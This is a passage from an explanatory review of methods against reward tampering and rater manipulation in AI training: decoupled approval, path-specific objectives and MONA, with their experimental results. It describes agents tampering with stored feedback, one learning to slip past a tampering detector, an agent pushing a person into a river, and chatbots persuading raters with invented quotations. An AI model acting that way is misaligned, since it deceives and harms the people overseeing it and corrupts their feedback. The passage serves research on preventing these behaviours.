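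Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Developers would have to settle a great deal in advance to avoid this, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But a main attraction of human feedback is that people can correct a system when it does something nobody foresaw.

### Feedback on an action the system didn't take

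In ordinary training, a system takes an action and gets feedback on that action. If taking the action raises the feedback, training makes the action more likely. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) breaks this link by having the policy draw two actions independently at each step. The system carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and training changes only the probability of the action it asked about. The feedback is the supervisor's approval, which takes an action's later consequences into account, so training can treat each step separately.

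Suppose a system can either work, which the supervisor rates at 5, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next feedback. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 5. With decoupled approval, if the system presses the button 30% of the time, the feedback rises by an average of 3 points whichever action the system asks about. Working then averages 8 and pressing the button averages 3. Working keeps this 5-point lead however often the system presses the button.

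The method relies on an assumption about how feedback goes wrong:

observed feedback = true approval of the action asked about + c,

where c may depend on what the system did but not on what it asked about. Since the system draws the two actions independently, c has the same average for every question and doesn't change which action training favours.

If an earlier compliment improves a user's mood and makes them rate every later answer a point higher, the extra point doesn't favour any particular answer. Comparisons give similar protection, because an equal boost to both answers cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula.

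Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world in which Kumar and colleagues stored feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. Moving one block corrupted the next reading, and moving the other corrupted all later ones. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

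| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
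| Reward that the system couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard training methods. Decoupled approval with policy gradients did as well as could be expected, since even the system with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident.

Most of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time. Systems that received approval for their own actions mostly collected apples, but grabbed a block if they happened to come near one. Decoupling removed most or all of the remaining excess block-grabbing.

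Uesato and colleagues found that penalizing detected tampering failed to prevent it. The detector caught every case in a system that hadn't trained against it, but a system that had learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

No people gave feedback in these experiments. The approval came from a neural network trained on the task with the true rewards, so it judged actions well and persuasion could not change its judgments. The blocks also allowed only simple tampering. Kumar and colleagues note that moving them can shift the feedback by a constant amount but can't permanently raise it only for particular actions.

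Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the feedback specifically on itself, and they acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption. A persuasive answer is one of these actions. The chatbot could send the plain answer and ask for feedback on the one with the invented quotation, but the rater has to read that answer to rate it, and reading it misleads them. The answer with the quotation still gets 9 points against 7 for the plain one, so training still favours it. Uesato and colleagues suggest that some guarantees might still hold if the policy rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions. That could help if an action had to be carried out to raise its own rating, but a persuasive answer raises its rating whenever a rater reads it, even if the chatbot never sends it.

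Decoupling is more promising for the assistant that hides error messages than for one that writes persuasive answers. A rater can read a proposed command to hide the errors without anyone running it, and can reject it if they understand what it does. But a rater who reads a proposed persuasive answer is already exposed to its persuasion, because the proposal and the action are the same text.

### Leaving one causal path out of the score

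In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) have the developer name the part of the world that the system must not use as a means to its goal. They call this part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate action, as a person's political beliefs might be. The system then scores each action by the return it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action.

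In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person. Farquhar and colleagues labeled the person's position "delicate" and calculated scores as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing them then gained the agent nothing, so it took the long path. If the person fell in for some other reason, the agent took the short path.

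Several earlier designs fit this framework and differ in what they use for the delicate part. Counterfactual reward uses what would have happened under a harmless policy, decoupled approval uses a separate draw from the system's own policy, and a third design uses a model of the person's preferences frozen at the start.

The second experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, because they argued that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by being useful. Their method slowed but didn't stop the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

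Removing the incentive to influence raters makes a system safe only if its accidental effects are harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are already influenced from many directions. A chatbot might fail this condition if it learned a persuasive style by imitating examples, since it could then mislead raters even with no incentive to do so.

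Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, contrast path-specific objectives with penalties for changing a person's preferences. A penalty gives the system a reason to stop people from developing new interests, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no reason to cause or prevent such changes. However, a path-specific objective also does nothing about echo chambers that form as a side effect.

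Choosing what is delicate can settle a dispute about values before training begins. If Bob's and Diana's standards are both delicate and the default is to do nothing, the system leaves both alone, because natural Bob and tired Diana both object to interference. A developer could make only Bob's standards delicate and allow the trainer to change Diana's. This would produce the results many people want, but only because the developer had already decided which influence was acceptable.

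The persuasive answer is difficult to handle because its text affects the rating only through what the rater believes after reading it. If all of those beliefs are treated as delicate, every answer gets the same score. If only beliefs about the document are treated as delicate, the score reflects how well an answer fits what the rater already thought. The invented quotation then doesn't raise the score, but neither does a real quotation that corrects the rater's mistake. To reward only the real quotation, the developer would have to check which one is in the document.

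*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* uses a narrower definition, which counts an influence as manipulation only if it leaves the person worse off. This definition would permit the real quotation, but to apply it the developer would need to know what is good for the rater, which the ratings were supposed to reveal.

The score also depends on something nobody can observe, such as how a person who read an answer would have rated it if their earlier beliefs had not changed. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step, so a developer needs a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. Beliefs are also hard to measure.

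### Many steps and single answers

These designs are more useful against influence that builds up over time, because a developer can separate an action from the later ratings it affects. *MONA* (2025) does this by training a system on the following reward for each step:

reward = immediate reward + approval.

In this design, approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. Training doesn't credit an action with any reward that arrives later, so the system's planning comes from the overseer's foresight. The first step of an opaque plan that succeeds ten steps later gets no extra reward unless the overseer thinks that step is a good idea.

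This design could help with the simulated users who enjoyed their first cigarette and then rated the rest of the conversation more generously. Those later ratings would no longer reward the message that encouraged them to smoke. The message would instead need approval from the overseer, who would presumably object if they were someone other than the user. If the overseer were the same user, asked afterwards, the incentive to encourage smoking could return.

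According to *MONA*, its method reduces multi-step reward hacking and leaves developers with the single-step kind, which is supposedly easier to address. That is plausible when a rater can recognise the trick in one action, but a single step can also be a wrong answer that persuades the rater. Ward and colleagues point out that a person has to observe behaviour before judging it, so the incentive to influence them exists even in one exchange. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned harmful influence when training optimised only one or two turns ahead.

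Developers could also use each round of ratings only to train a new model from scratch, so that a model that changes its raters' tastes would not be rewarded for it in later rounds. But the new model would still learn to write what those raters liked, including answers with invented quotations.

For single answers, the more direct remedy is to give raters better information, for example through software that marks which quotations are real or a second model that points out errors. Ward and colleagues note that this leaves the incentive in place and adds a reason to deceive the second model, although deception may become harder.

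The second model could instead summarise what an answer is meant to make its reader believe, and the rater could judge the summary without reading the answer. This would remove much of the effect of flattery or a confident tone. But unless the second model checked the document, its summary could repeat the invented quotation.
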